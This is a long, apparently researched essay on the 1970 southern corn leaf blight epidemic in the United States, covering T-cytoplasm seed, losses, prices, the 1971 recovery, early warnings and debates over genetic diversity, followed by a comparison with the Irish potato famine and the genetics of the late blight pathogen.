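Doyle and Bruns both put the cost at about $1 billion. Clough reports that farmers received an average of $1.35 a bushel from October to January, 25 cents more than a year earlier. At that price, 700 million bushels would have been worth $945 million, compared with $770 million at the previous season's price. The $1 billion estimate therefore seems to be based on the higher price, which the loss of corn had helped to raise.

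Because of the same price rise, corn growers as a group may have lost very little. The 4.1 billion bushels they harvested were worth about $5.5 billion at $1.35, while 4.8 billion bushels at $1.10 would have been worth $5.3 billion. The comparison is rough because farmers fed much of their corn to their own animals instead of selling it. The gains went to growers in places like Minnesota who had a good crop to sell at the higher price, and not to farmers in Georgia or southern Indiana who had nothing to sell.

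### Why 1970 is hard to find on a yield chart

The 1970 epidemic is not obvious in the long-run record of American corn yields, though a major disaster should be. A commenter quoted in *Blight is right*, a post on a crop-diversity blog, once showed an audience about 70 years of US yield data with the dates removed, and nobody could pick out the blight year. The blog's author tried the same test and agreed that 1970 does not look extraordinary.

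This is partly because yields had risen so quickly that a bad year in 1970 was still better than a good year not long before. Removing the upward trend makes 1970 easier to see, though it still looks milder than 1988, a year of widespread drought, or 1993, when floods ruined many farms. But the drop was large for its time. Clough reported that the average yield of all feed grains, which include sorghum, oats and barley as well as corn, fell 13 percent from 1969 to 1970, the sharpest fall in 20 years.

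The other reason is that the chart shows a national average. The county maps show yields far below expectation in the Southeast and normal or better in the north and west, so the average understates how badly the disease hit the places it reached.

The objection still shows that one season of blight did no more harm to national production than a bad drought, and that calling 1970 a near-famine is an exaggeration. It does not show that genetic uniformity was harmless. *Blight is right* argues that the weather in 1970 was fine, so the disease must have caused the fall. That goes too far, given the western drought. Darrel Good, an Illinois specialist in corn yields whom the author consulted, was fairly sure that the blight had caused the decline but thought its effect was hard to separate from the weather's.

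The chart also does not show the role of luck. The national figure would have been worse if the western Corn Belt had been wet in August 1970, and the country might have had a second bad year if the summer of 1971 had been as warm and damp as the one before.

### Prices, reserves and food

The markets reacted before anyone had reliable figures for the losses. On Friday 14 August, after Iowa State University reported the blight in Iowa, the price of corn futures (contracts for delivery at a later date) rose steeply in Chicago. Rumours that half the crop might be lost set off a panic the next week. On one day traders exchanged 193 million bushels, a record for the Chicago Board of Trade, and between 17 and 20 August the futures price rose 30 cents a bushel. The Board made traders put up more cash for each contract, and by 23 August the Secretary of Agriculture, Clifford Hardin, had opened the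 government's corn reserves to calm the market. Hardin later told President Nixon that private forecasts of losses between 10 and 50 percent had been exaggerated, and the highest of them certainly were.

Corn prices stayed high through the winter. In January 1971 farmers were getting $1.42 a bushel, 27 percent more than a year earlier, according to USDA's *Farm Cost Situation* (1971). Livestock farmers, who had to buy corn, fared much worse. The return on each dollar of feed given to hogs fell from $3.08 to $1.29, although a glut of hogs also contributed to the drop.

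Food supplies were never in much danger, because the country had about a billion bushels of corn left over from earlier harvests. Clough expected Americans and foreign buyers to use around 4.5 billion bushels in the 1970–71 season, about 400 million more than the new crop. The reserve could cover the difference and still have 600 to 700 million bushels left.

Farmers could also switch to other feeds. Oats and barley cost only 82 percent as much as corn by weight, far below their usual relative price, and stocks of both were at record levels. Wheat was also cheap enough to feed to animals. USDA's *Wheat Situation* predicted that larger exports and more feeding would reduce wheat stocks of 883 million bushels by about 200 million.

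Most of the corn went to feed animals, so a shortage meant slightly higher meat and egg prices for American households. The biologist Garrison Wilkes thought the same crop failure would have been disastrous in countries such as Guatemala or Kenya, where people get half their calories directly from corn. A second bad year would have been harder for the United States too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Agricultural Letter* (1971) reported that by September 1971 the corn reserve had fallen to its lowest level in two decades.

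### Finding seed for 1971

The remedy was simple in principle because seed companies could go back to normal cytoplasm and detasselling without first finding or breeding a resistant plant.

They could make the change quickly because they had kept the normal lines, which they needed to pollinate the sterile ones.

The recovery depended just as much on knowing what to change. Hooker and his Illinois colleagues David Smith and Sung Lim had seen the disease in the autumn of 1969 and linked it to T cytoplasm by the following spring. Smith later recalled that the experiments that defined the problem also revealed the solution, so another ten years of research weren't needed. Without this finding, breeders might have spent years searching for resistance among the nuclear genes.

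The diagnosis still came too late for most of the 1971 seed. Hooker's paper describing race T appeared in August 1970, when the plants that would produce that seed were already in the field. Several companies grew an extra crop over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. For the rest, they relied on the seed they had. The USDA totaled the seed that companies had reported by early February 1971, and much of the normal seed in that count was probably already in storage. The table gives the totals in millions of acres. "Blends" are mixtures of normal and T-cytoplasm seed.

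| Region | Corn planted in 1970 | Normal seed for 1971 | Blends | T-cytoplasm seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep South | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mid-South | 7.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Pennsylvania, New York, New England | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Corn Belt | 40.2 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 17.5 |
| Northern states | 10.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Total | 64.7 | 15.6 | 25.2 | 26.3 |

Normal seed made up about 23 percent of the total. If the blends were half normal, as companies told farmers, then about 58 percent of the plants from this seed would have had T cytoplasm, compared with 85 to 90 percent in 1970. The actual share may have been higher, because the table covers only companies that produced about 80 percent of the country's seed, and the USDA assumed that the remaining companies had mostly the T type.

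Normal seed, which resisted the blight, made up two-thirds of the supply in the Deep South but only a fifth in the Corn Belt. Doyle explains that the seed sent south was meant to form a buffer zone against another advance of the blight from Florida. Within the Corn Belt, farmers in Illinois, Indiana, eastern Iowa and Missouri, where the blight had been bad, planted more of the resistant seed. Companies sold much of the susceptible seed in Nebraska, Kansas, western Iowa and the northern states, where cool or dry weather had held the disease back.

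Price partly determined which farmers got which seed. Most companies charged the most for normal seed and the least for T-cytoplasm seed. Some farmers paid two or three times the going rate for normal seed on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload. Others planted seed saved from their own hybrids, despite its lower vigour, or new hybrids that had not had the usual years of testing.

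### Watching the 1971 crop from the air

Nobody compiled accurate information on the 1970 epidemic until well after the growing season, according to *Results of the 1971 Corn Blight Watch Experiment* (MacDonald, Bauer and colleagues, 1972). To avoid another such delay, the USDA and NASA joined two universities, the Air Force and the agricultural agencies of seven states in the Corn Blight Watch, which followed the disease through the summer of 1971. The study area contained over 60 percent of the country's corn acreage, according to Allen's *Ground Data Measurements Program*.

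Statisticians chose 210 strips of land, each a mile wide and eight or ten miles long. Every two weeks, an aircraft at 60,000 feet photographed them on infrared film, on which healthy plants look bright red and sick or dead ones pink to grey. A second aircraft flew over part of Indiana and Illinois at 5,000 feet with a scanner that recorded 12 bands of light and heat. Observers also visited about 1,800 fields and graded the infection from 0 to 5, so analysts could check the pictures against their grades. NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974) describes the agreement between the two as quite good.

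The fungus survived the winter in the Corn Belt, so it appeared there earlier in 1971 than in 1970, and by mid-July observers had found it in 600 counties. But the disease did not get much worse. In the last week of August, about 55 percent of the acreage in the test area had slight or mild infection, and less than 20 percent had moderate or severe infection, including about 5 percent with severe infection. Corn yields that year were the highest on record.

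When reports of widespread blight reached the USDA in July, it could check them against the Watch's results, which showed very few fields with more than mild infection. NASA thought the monitoring also seemed to steady corn prices. The Watch could not yet predict the harvest, because nobody had worked out how infection at a given date affected the final yield.

T-cytoplasm fields that had reached blight grade 4 by the end of July yielded an average of 57 bushels an acre. Fields that reached the same grade in early September averaged 101, about as much as T-cytoplasm fields with no visible blight. An infection that arrives once the grain has nearly filled does little damage, so a delay of a few weeks could save most of a crop.

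### Weather or seed?

Bauer considered weather the most important reason for the mild epidemic of 1971. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant 10 days to two weeks earlier than usual, and the corn grew quickly in good conditions in May and June. The weather then turned cool and dry from mid-July to mid-August, when the disease would normally build up. In many areas, lesions spread little beyond the lower leaves. In a Georgia field trial that year, Sumner and Littrell found more lesions on corn planted in mid-April than on corn planted in mid-March (*Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations on Epidemiology*), which supports the idea that early planting helped.

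Other accounts attribute more of the recovery to resistant seed. NASA lists greater use of resistant varieties, early planting, the cool spell and a larger planted area as causes, without ranking them. The Chicago Fed credits both resistant seed and the weather. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* attributes the end of the epidemic to timely public research.

The evidence for Bauer's view is fairly strong, at least for 1971. More than half the plants were probably still susceptible, and the fungus started earlier than in 1970. The cool weather can explain why the disease stalled on T-cytoplasm plants it had already infected, but the new seed cannot.

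However, Bauer's own maps suggest that the resistant seed mattered more than its modest quantity implies. In 1971 the blight was worst in parts of the Corn Belt where farmers had planted very little T-cytoplasm seed. These were largely the areas that had suffered in 1970, so farmers there had bought a lot of resistant seed. If companies had spread the susceptible seed evenly, much more of it would have been growing where the disease was most severe. Settling the matter would have required growing the 1970 seed in a cool summer or the 1971 seed in a damp one, and nobody did this.

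The size of the 1971 harvest depended on more than the course of the disease. In September, the Chicago Fed expected a crop of 5.3 billion bushels, 28 percent more than in 1970. Nearly half of that increase came from extra land. Farmers had planted 6.8 million more acres of corn because prices were high and a new federal programme let them plant as much as they liked once they had set aside a fifth of their base acreage. High prices therefore helped considerably to refill the country's reserves, though they did much less to stop the fungus.

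The weather protected the crop in the summer of 1971, while seed companies went back to detasselling and produced enough normal-cytoplasm seed for the whole country to plant in 1972. Race T then stopped being a problem for American farmers, whatever the weather. Farmers paid for the extra labour through the price of hybrid seed corn, which rose from an average of $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 by 1974.

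## Whether the epidemic could have been foreseen, and what reviewers concluded

Seed companies got rid of race T by returning to normal cytoplasm, which they could have done at any time in the 1960s. Whether they should have done so before 1970 depends on what anyone knew then about T cytoplasm and disease. Breeders in the Philippines first noticed a connection, followed by plant pathologists in Wisconsin and then Hooker's group in Illinois.

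### Reports from the Philippines

In the 1950s, American breeders ran a few small tests of whether sterile cytoplasm affected disease. In a 1954 note, Everett and Loesch reported that male-sterile plants grew as tall as comparable fertile ones and yielded as much. The sterile plants did worse only in a very preliminary test with two fungi, one that causes smut and one that rots stalks. A follow-up the next year, *Reaction of cytoplasmic male sterile plants to Gibberella zeae and Ustilago zeae*, showed no significant difference in stalk rot, and the fertile plants had more smut in their tassels.

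The Philippine reports were about *Bipolaris maydis* itself. According to Doyle, two plant breeders there wrote in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus had badly damaged some of their hybrids, beginning as early as 1957. They had bred these hybrids from American inbreds with T cytoplasm. Students at the agricultural college in Los Baños also studied the disease. Cabanting's thesis, *The reaction to Helminthosporium leaf spot and pollen fertility of crosses*, describes a 1962 wet-season trial of crosses between nine standard Philippine inbreds and a male-sterile one. The library catalogues the thesis under 2022. Villareal (1963) examined the cytoplasm's role directly in a master's thesis, *The effect of "T" cytoplasm on susceptibility to helminthosporium leaf spot*.

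Bruns says the mutant fungus was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, which would make it the same race T that reached the Corn Belt eight years later. This is plausible because race O does not harm T-cytoplasm plants more than others, but the surviving isolates of race T are too recent to confirm it.

Doyle describes the conclusions of two Americans who looked into the reports. Donald Duvick, a breeder at Pioneer Hi-Bred, wrote in 1965 that, as far as he knew, nobody in the United States had noticed any difference between T and normal cytoplasm. He suggested that the sterile plants were less vigorous and that Philippine conditions made this worse. Everett and Loesch's measurements gave this idea little support, at least for plants grown in American conditions.

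In 1963 Hooker and his colleagues took the inbreds that had proved vulnerable in the Philippines, in both normal and T-cytoplasm versions, and tested them against *Bipolaris maydis*. They saw no difference between the versions, because the fungus they used was not race T, and they did not publish the result. Their test showed that T cytoplasm was safe from the strain they had used, but the Philippine reports suggested that a different strain might be able to attack it. Growing the paired inbreds in a Philippine field would have been a better test of that possibility.

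The seed industry was spreading T cytoplasm so quickly that this evidence easily justified a further test, though abandoning the trait would have been hard to justify.

The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the epidemic in 1972 and gave little weight to the Philippine reports. Its committee pointed out that neither report had warned of an epidemic, and supposed that the breeders had not wanted to extrapolate from a tropical climate to the world's main corn regions. That may well explain their silence, but American readers could see the danger more easily because they knew how much of their own crop had T cytoplasm. Hooker helped write the Academy's study, so the committee was partly judging how one of its own members had responded.

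### Yellow leaf blight in Wisconsin

The next evidence came from yellow leaf blight, which is caused by *Phyllosticta maydis*. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, recalled in 2020 that the superintendent of the university's Hancock research station had called him in the autumn of 1967 about strange symptoms on a nearby seed producer's corn. Worf took samples and spent part of the winter identifying the fungus as a species of *Phyllosticta*.

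The cool, wet spring of 1968 suited the disease, which affected farmers who grew corn on the same land every year, especially on low ground. Seed producers had even more trouble. In their crossing fields, Worf saw that the seed parents, which had T cytoplasm, were badly blighted, while the pollen parents beside them were hardly affected.

This did not yet prove that the cytoplasm was responsible, because the two parents of a hybrid also have different nuclear genes. So Worf and his colleague Deane Arny planted inbreds at Hancock that differed genetically only in whether they had T cytoplasm. The plants with T cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were resistant. Worf calls this the first observation to show what was about to happen to the Corn Belt. It may have been the first in the United States, but the Philippine breeders had seen the problem earlier, and with the fungus that later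 caused the epidemic.

In the autumn of 1968 Worf presented the findings to seed producers and suggested that they go back to normal cytoplasm in seed for vulnerable sites. One man asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf later learned that he was Clyde Black of Iowa, the chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade. Worf credits other seed producers, who had been open and helpful, with making the quick diagnosis possible.

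One participant told this story more than fifty years after the event, and it doesn't show how the seed trade as a whole reacted. Worf, Arny and two colleagues did not publish their work on the disease until 1970, so many companies may not have heard of the result before then.

In 1968, seed companies still had time to change the 1970 crop, because its seed would be grown in the summer of 1969 and they had normal-cytoplasm versions of their inbreds. But Worf recommended normal cytoplasm only for vulnerable sites. If every company had followed his advice, most American corn would probably still have had T cytoplasm when race T arrived. The companies would at least have had a larger stock of resistant seed and more workers who knew how to detassel.

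At least one large seed company changed course before the epidemic, and could evidently afford to do so. Doyle reports that Funk Brothers of Illinois noticed in 1968 that popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and to milder strains of blight, and went back to producing an older kind of hybrid. In October 1970, while its competitors were looking for resistant seed, Funk raised the price of its own by 17 percent.

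### Hooker's warning and the lawsuits

Hooker's group isolated race T from an Illinois cornfield by September 1969. In a warning the following spring, which Shike quotes, Hooker wrote that most of the crop was now susceptible and exposed to a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. This went further than noting that the cytoplasm was uniform. He was right, but the seed for 1970 had already been harvested.

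Doyle dates the statement's publication to August 1970. If few people outside Illinois saw it in the spring, farmers could not have used it when deciding what to plant. A public warning in April might have persuaded some of them to grow less corn or look for the few hybrids with normal cytoplasm. It might also have made the USDA more cautious in its 1 August forecast of a record harvest.

In 1971 Hooker defended the seed companies, telling the American Society of Agronomy that they had not known of the potential susceptibility in time to inform customers or significantly change seed production for the 1970 season. His claim fits the dates for race T, but it is harder to accept for T cytoplasm and disease in general, because Worf had told a group of seed producers about that in 1968.

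A group of Iowa farmers brought a class action against some sixty companies, including Pioneer, for losses of about $100 million. They alleged that company officials had known about the susceptibility before 1969, perhaps as early as 1962, the year of the first Philippine report. They also claimed that the companies had known by February 1970 that the blight was epidemic in Florida, and had warned nobody. The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the case because the farmers had not brought it properly as a class action. Some then sued individually and received settlements that covered their court costs, but neither the class action nor the settlements established what the companies had known.

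### The Academy's study of 1972

The National Academy of Sciences published *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* in August 1972. The National Research Council later explained that the scientists who wrote it worried other major crops could suffer similar epidemics. The report concluded that American corn plants had become, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins", and that most other major crops were also uniform and vulnerable. It attributed this uniformity to strong economic and legal pressures, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop and marketing orders that required particular varieties of fruit and vegetables.

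Their best-known evidence was how much land farmers planted with the few most popular varieties of each crop. Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984) compared these figures with later ones. The table shows the percentage of each crop's area planted with its six leading varieties. For corn, it shows the percentage planted with hybrids that had one of the six leading inbreds as a parent.

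| Crop | About 1970 | About 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 71 | 43 |
| Cotton | 68 | 38 |
| Soybeans | 56 | 42 |
| Wheat | 41 | 38 |

The corn figure for 1970 probably understates how closely related the hybrids were. The most popular inbred, B37, was a parent of hybrids on 26 percent of the area, and B14, another leading line, came from the same breeding population.

According to Duvick, the committee recommended that farmers grow more varieties on a wide scale. It wanted breeders to diversify both their new varieties and the stocks they bred from. It also wanted the government to do more to collect, store and describe the world's old crop varieties, which were disappearing quickly.

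These were sensible precautions against many diseases, but they addressed the cause of the 1970 epidemic only indirectly. The 71 percent measures similarity in nuclear genes, and sixty leading inbreds would have been just as susceptible as six if breeders had converted them all to T cytoplasm. In a 1976 evaluation, the USDA also confused nuclear uniformity with cytoplasmic uniformity when it blamed the small number of breeding parents for creating the conditions for the blight.

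There is some evidence that the nuclear genes were also a problem. The Sun's *Tarnished Gold*, a magazine article, lists several other corn diseases that struck in the 1960s, including a virus that cost Ohio farmers more than $5 million in 1964. The article blames genetically weak hybrids for these losses. But diseases that appear after a crop becomes more uniform may have other causes, and the list includes the *Phyllosticta* blight of 1968, which was another result of T cytoplasm.

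### Corporate failure or bad luck

The Academy did not accuse anyone of negligence, but later writers did. Pat Mooney, a Canadian activist, used the epidemic in his campaign against corporate control of seed. In a chapter of *Seeds of the earth* (1979) on biases in corporate breeding, he argued that companies prefer crops they can sell as hybrids because farmers have to buy new hybrid seed every year. He thought this preference made crops more uniform and more vulnerable, and that the many brand names on corn seed had hidden how similar the seed was.

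The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg argued in 1988 that the public research system had helped to cause the blight by letting itself become subordinate to private seed companies. He was answering President Nixon and others, who had praised the system for responding so quickly.

The historian Helen Anne Curry (2023), in *Breeding confusion*, explains that activists in the 1970s were fighting new laws that gave companies intellectual property in plant varieties. They used hybrid corn as an example of where such control might lead, because it already kept farmers from saving seed, and the blight made the example much more alarming. Curry thinks the argument was politically effective but left people confused about what a hybrid is. Critics also applied the word to the new wheat and rice varieties of the 1960s, for example, although farmers could save and replant seed from those crops.

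The warnings support part of the case against the seed companies. The companies got the savings from T cytoplasm, while farmers took most of the risk and had no practical way to tell that rival brands contained the same cytoplasm. When Worf suggested a limited return to normal seed, the most prominent supplier of inbreds at the meeting attacked him for it.

Mooney puts too much weight on hybrids and corporations. Hybrid corn had covered nearly all of the Corn Belt since the end of the 1930s without an epidemic like this one, and the resistant crop of 1972 was also hybrid. Public scientists had discovered and developed T cytoplasm, and the leading inbreds of 1970 were public too. When the reports came from the Philippines, a company breeder and a university pathologist both failed to see their importance.

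Kloppenburg's argument is stronger on this point, because he expected public scientists to do work that served the seed industry. Worf's case counts against it, though, because he was a public scientist who gave the industry advice it did not want, based on an experiment at a public research station.

Plant pathologists Balint-Kurti and Pataky take the opposing view in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*. They reject the textbook account that breeders made a catastrophic mistake. They call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky consequence of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, and present its resolution as a success for public research.

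They are right about the period when companies adopted T cytoplasm. Almost every known case of disease resistance in plants depended on genes in the nucleus, and even in 1971 Hooker described the role of cytoplasm in the blight as "most unusual". It would be unfair to blame a breeder in 1955 for not expecting cytoplasm to affect susceptibility to disease.

Bad luck explains less of what happened after the Hancock test. By the autumn of 1968, some people in the seed trade knew that T cytoplasm made corn susceptible to one fungus in American fields, and anyone who had read the Philippine reports had reason to suspect that it did the same for a second. It was by then easy to suspect that the cytoplasm might be a general weakness, even though nobody could have predicted that race T would spread through the Corn Belt in 1970. Most companies still went on using T cytoplasm for nearly all their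 seed.

Bad luck started the epidemic, but the loss was so large because seed companies had put so much of the crop on T cytoplasm. J. Artie Browning, a plant pathologist at Iowa State University, compared the 46 million acres of T-cytoplasm corn to a dry prairie "waiting for a spark". If seed companies had kept half the crop on normal cytoplasm, the same fungus would have destroyed much less corn. However, no single company chose how much T-cytoplasm corn the country grew, and a company that went back to detasselling by itself would have paid the full cost while reducing the country's risk only slightly.

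Around the fortieth anniversary of the epidemic, Pataky told Shike that it had taught the seed industry that "without diversity, we are vulnerable". This is compatible with his later view, because the companies could have been unlucky in their choice of cytoplasm and still unwise to use it in almost all their corn.

### How much diversity is enough

In 1981 Duvick asked the leaders of 125 breeding programmes for corn, cotton, soybeans, wheat and sorghum what had changed since the Academy's study, and 101 replied. Only 10 percent called genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop, 46 percent said it was not serious, and the rest had some concern. Among corn breeders, 64 percent thought it was not serious. Wheat breeders were the most worried, probably because new races of rust had repeatedly ruined American wheat. Breeders in public programmes were more concerned than those in companies.

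These opinions came from people whose own work was being criticized, and Duvick was still at Pioneer. His figures on what farmers grew are better evidence. As the table shows, the six leading corn inbreds' share of the area fell from 71 to 43 percent in about ten years. Doyle, however, used the same 43 percent to argue that not much had changed.

Duvick agreed that farmers would keep planting a few favourite varieties, but thought critics overlooked other kinds of diversity. One came from replacing varieties over time. A successful corn hybrid lasted about seven years, and by 1979 a newer inbred, B73, had overtaken B37 as the most popular. Another was breeders' stock of alternatives: 454 corn hybrids on the market, 7,642 more in advanced trials, and at least 2,800 acceptable inbreds from which to make others.

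To show how many hybrids this made possible, he calculated that crossing 500 inbreds with another 500 would give 124,750 combinations. The correct number is 250,000, so he understated his case. His figure is the number of crosses possible within a single set of 500 inbreds (500 × 499 ÷ 2).

Neither kind of diversity would have stopped race T, though, because breeders routinely converted new hybrids to T cytoplasm as well.

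William Brown, the chairman of Pioneer, made a related objection to the Academy's advice, arguing that more varieties do not protect a crop unless some of them have genes that resist the disease. His *Genetic Diversity and Genetic Vulnerability* (1983) gives the example of a tropical rust that spread across east Africa in the early 1950s. Farmers there grew open-pollinated corn that varied enormously, yet all the local varieties were susceptible.

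Duvick gave a similar example from Texas, where a disease called sorghum downy mildew began to attack corn in the 1970s. Breeders found good resistance in several ordinary Corn Belt inbreds but none in a set of lines from different Caribbean and Central American varieties, which looked far more diverse.

Brown and Duvick were right that counting varieties is a poor way to measure protection, but their examples also show why diversity is worth keeping. East African corn recovered because breeders brought in resistant plants from the Caribbean and Mexico. When two new viruses attacked American corn, breeders found resistance in inbreds with some Cuban or Argentine ancestry. Neither man disputed the value of diversity. Duvick called the government's neglect of its seed collections inexcusable, and Brown complained that breeders could make little use of the country's 400,000 stored samples because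 hardly anyone had tested them.

### The loss of public figures

Checking how uniform American corn was became harder after Duvick's survey. In 1993 the National Research Council reported that the USDA and many other national agencies had recently stopped collecting data on how much land farmers planted with each variety. Seed companies kept their sales figures secret. Pedigrees of privately bred varieties were also unavailable, so an outsider could not easily tell whether two brands had the same parents. Repeating the comparison between 1970 and 1980 would therefore have required the companies' cooperation.

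Even the old figures would not have revealed the danger in the 1960s, because they recorded inbreds and not cytoplasm. The National Research Council recommended tracking the area planted with each major variety, along with the evolution of pests and diseases and the genes that the major varieties shared. The shared genes were the hardest to identify. In one of the few thorough studies, researchers traced the ancestry of rice varieties from 27 breeding programmes over 20 years and found that improved varieties across Asia had disturbingly similar family trees.

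## The potato blight and famine in Ireland

Farmers grow potatoes from tubers, so all the plants of a variety share all their genes. This made Irish potatoes in the 1840s more genetically uniform than American corn in 1970, which consisted of many hybrids that shared one cytoplasm. Late blight, a disease new to Europe, reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. It destroyed about a third of that year's potatoes and nearly all of the next year's. About a million people, roughly one in eight of the population, died in the famine that followed.

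The Lumper, the potato variety that much of the Irish poor ate, explains less of the famine than popular accounts often suggest. The blight also killed other varieties, and other countries lost much of their potato crop without starvation on anything like the same scale.

### A crop of clones

Potato flowers can produce berries with hundreds of seeds. These seeds come from sexual reproduction and differ genetically from the parent, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explains, so breeders use them to create new varieties. Farmers instead plant tubers, which grow into clones of the parent plant. All the plants of a variety are therefore copies of one individual, and a disease that can kill one Lumper can kill them all. Replanting tubers also gives the crop almost no chance of producing a resistant plant, whereas a field grown from true seed might occasionally produce one.

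The Lumper probably came from Scotland. *A Heritage of Beauty* (2019), the Irish Garden Plant Society's register of Irish garden plants, dates its first mention to 1808. Irish farmers at that time grew dozens of varieties, and one writer claimed in 1812 that every county had its own favourite. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda explains in *The Lumper Potato and the Famine* that the Lumper spread because it yielded more, grew on poor soil and was reliable. It was also watery and tasteless. When the English radical William Cobbett visited Waterford in 1834, he heard that labourers who dug the better Apple potatoes could not eat them, and had to dig Lumpers from another field for their dinner.

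It is less clear how much of the crop was Lumpers. Ó Gráda accepts that they were dominant by the 1840s but thinks historians have exaggerated how exclusively people relied on them. An official inquiry into poverty in 1835–36 heard from more than 1,500 witnesses, nearly all of whom named potatoes as the main food. Only 21 mentioned the poor quality of the local kind, and nine of these were in the western counties of Galway and Mayo. A folklore survey in the 1940s collected many other names for potatoes grown before the famine, including Pink Eyes, Thistlewhippers and Millers' Thumbs, though some names may have referred to the same potato.

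Historians have much better evidence for how heavily people relied on potatoes in general. In *Ireland's Great Famine* (2008), Ó Gráda estimates that the poorest third of the population, about three million people, ate almost nothing else. A working man ate 4 to 5 kilograms a day for most of the year. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda, in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850* (2007), put the average for the whole Irish population at 2.1 kilograms a day, three times the Dutch figure. Potatoes took up about 32 percent of Ireland's arable land, compared with 14 percent of Belgium's.

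### How the blight spread

Late blight is caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, an oomycete, or water mould, that looks like a fungus. Wind and water carry its sporangia, or spore cases, to new plants. There they grow directly into the plant or release smaller, swimming spores, according to *Late Blight Resistance Conferred by Rpi-Smira2/R8 in Potato Genotypes In Vitro*. Brown blotches appear on the leaf, more spores form, and the plant soon blackens and collapses. Birch and Cooke (2013), in *The early days of late blight*, put the time between generations at as little as a few days.

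Rain washes some of the spores into the soil, where they infect the tubers. Fruit Hill Farm's *Blight Resistant Potatoes* (2023), a seed merchant's guide, describes a red-brown rot that starts just under the skin and slowly moves inwards. A family could therefore lose potatoes that had already finished growing, or dig up a crop that then rotted in storage.

Infected tubers also carry the disease over long distances when people ship them as seed potatoes. The blight appeared around Philadelphia and New York in 1843. The next year, the Belgian government planted potatoes from North America on a farm in West Flanders, hoping to control two older potato diseases. Some of the plants developed odd brown flecks, and some of the harvest rotted. Zadoks (2008), in *The potato murrain on the European continent*, considers this the probable start of the European epidemic.

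In June 1845 people noticed the disease near Courtrai in Belgium. It spread through the Netherlands and northern France over the next few weeks, and reached eastern Ireland after mid-August and the rest of the country after mid-September. The weather in north-west Europe that year was only moderately favourable to infection. Zadoks therefore agrees with earlier researchers that the epidemic was severe because the potatoes were extremely susceptible.

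### One strain on both sides of the Atlantic

Nineteenth-century botanists dried and kept some of the blighted leaves, which still contain the pathogen's DNA. *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage* (Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues, 2013) compared the genomes of 11 such samples, collected in Europe and North America between 1845 and 1896, with those of 15 modern strains. The old samples all belonged to one clonal lineage, which the team named HERB-1. Their mitochondrial genomes differed by an average of 0.2 bases, compared with 3.9 among modern strains of the most similar type.

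Another group sequenced five more old samples and thought several lineages had reached Europe, because a sample from 1845 differed noticeably from one from 1889. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* (Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues, 2014) then measured both sets in the same way. The genetic distance between any two of the old samples was at most 0.013. Two members of US-1, the clone that dominated in the mid-twentieth century, were 0.024 apart, and members of different lineages were at least 0.05 apart. So the old samples were similar enough to be a single clone that had picked up a few mutations over the decades.

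Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method and many more samples. They examined 12 stretches of repetitive DNA in 183 samples, 66 of them historic. They found that all the historic samples from the United States and Europe belonged to one group, which they called FAM-1. FAM-1 survived in the United States for almost a hundred years. HERB-1 and FAM-1 are names for the same famine strain, based on different parts of its DNA.

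The strain doesn't seem to have been unusually dangerous. Many modern potatoes have resistance genes, which let a plant recognise particular proteins the pathogen attacks with and then defend itself. HERB-1 made versions of these proteins that several common resistance genes recognise, so Yoshida and colleagues think it would probably fail to infect most modern varieties. It devastated the potatoes of the 1840s because they had no such defence.

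Researchers have argued for decades about where the species came from. The case for Mexico is that the pathogen reproduces sexually in the Toluca Valley, infects wild relatives of the potato there, and is very diverse. Two of its close relatives also live in Mexico.

Coomber, Saville and colleagues (2025) argue in *A pangenome analysis reveals the center of origin and evolutionary history* that the blight pathogen, *Phytophthora infestans*, originated in the Andes. They compared 69 genomes from the pathogen and six related species. Its closest relatives were two South American species, and the Mexican species had split off earlier. Within *P. infestans*, the famine-era samples branched off first, then the modern South American ones, and the Mexican ones last. Trade also fits an Andean origin better than a Mexican one. Ships were bringing Andean potatoes to American and European ports in the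 1840s, while Mexico apparently exported none.

The order of branching is probably better evidence than present-day diversity, since a population that reproduces sexually can become diverse after it arrives somewhere. But the populations have interbred considerably, and for one analysis the team had to exclude some samples that didn't fit its expected groups. The Andes look like the more likely origin for now. Either way, Europeans had grown potatoes for almost three centuries without late blight, so growers had no reason to select resistant plants.

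### Would more varieties have saved the crop?

Top Crop Manager's *The Lumper a humble potato that changed history* gives the usual lesson of the famine, that farmers could not rely on one variety. South Americans grew hundreds, so they had others to eat if one failed.

For Ireland, the evidence is mostly against this. Ó Gráda points out that all the other varieties commonly sown at the time also succumbed. Similarly, McIntosh reports in *Irish lumper potato a catalyst to history* that a 2008 Irish agriculture department booklet on historical varieties describes most potatoes from before the famine as quite susceptible. The Irish Apple, which farmers had planted widely and praised highly, died out in the late 1840s.

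Irish potato yields in 1846 were about 88 percent below normal. If even a quarter of the crop had been resistant and had yielded normally, the loss could not have exceeded 75 percent. The Lumper was not the only potato grown in Ireland, so the other varieties must also have done very badly.

Farmers on the Continent grew many varieties, but in 1845 Belgium still lost 87 percent of its potatoes and the Netherlands 71 percent. Early potatoes in the Netherlands escaped because farmers had harvested them before the blight arrived, while later ones became seriously diseased. People depended on the late varieties for food that would keep through the winter.

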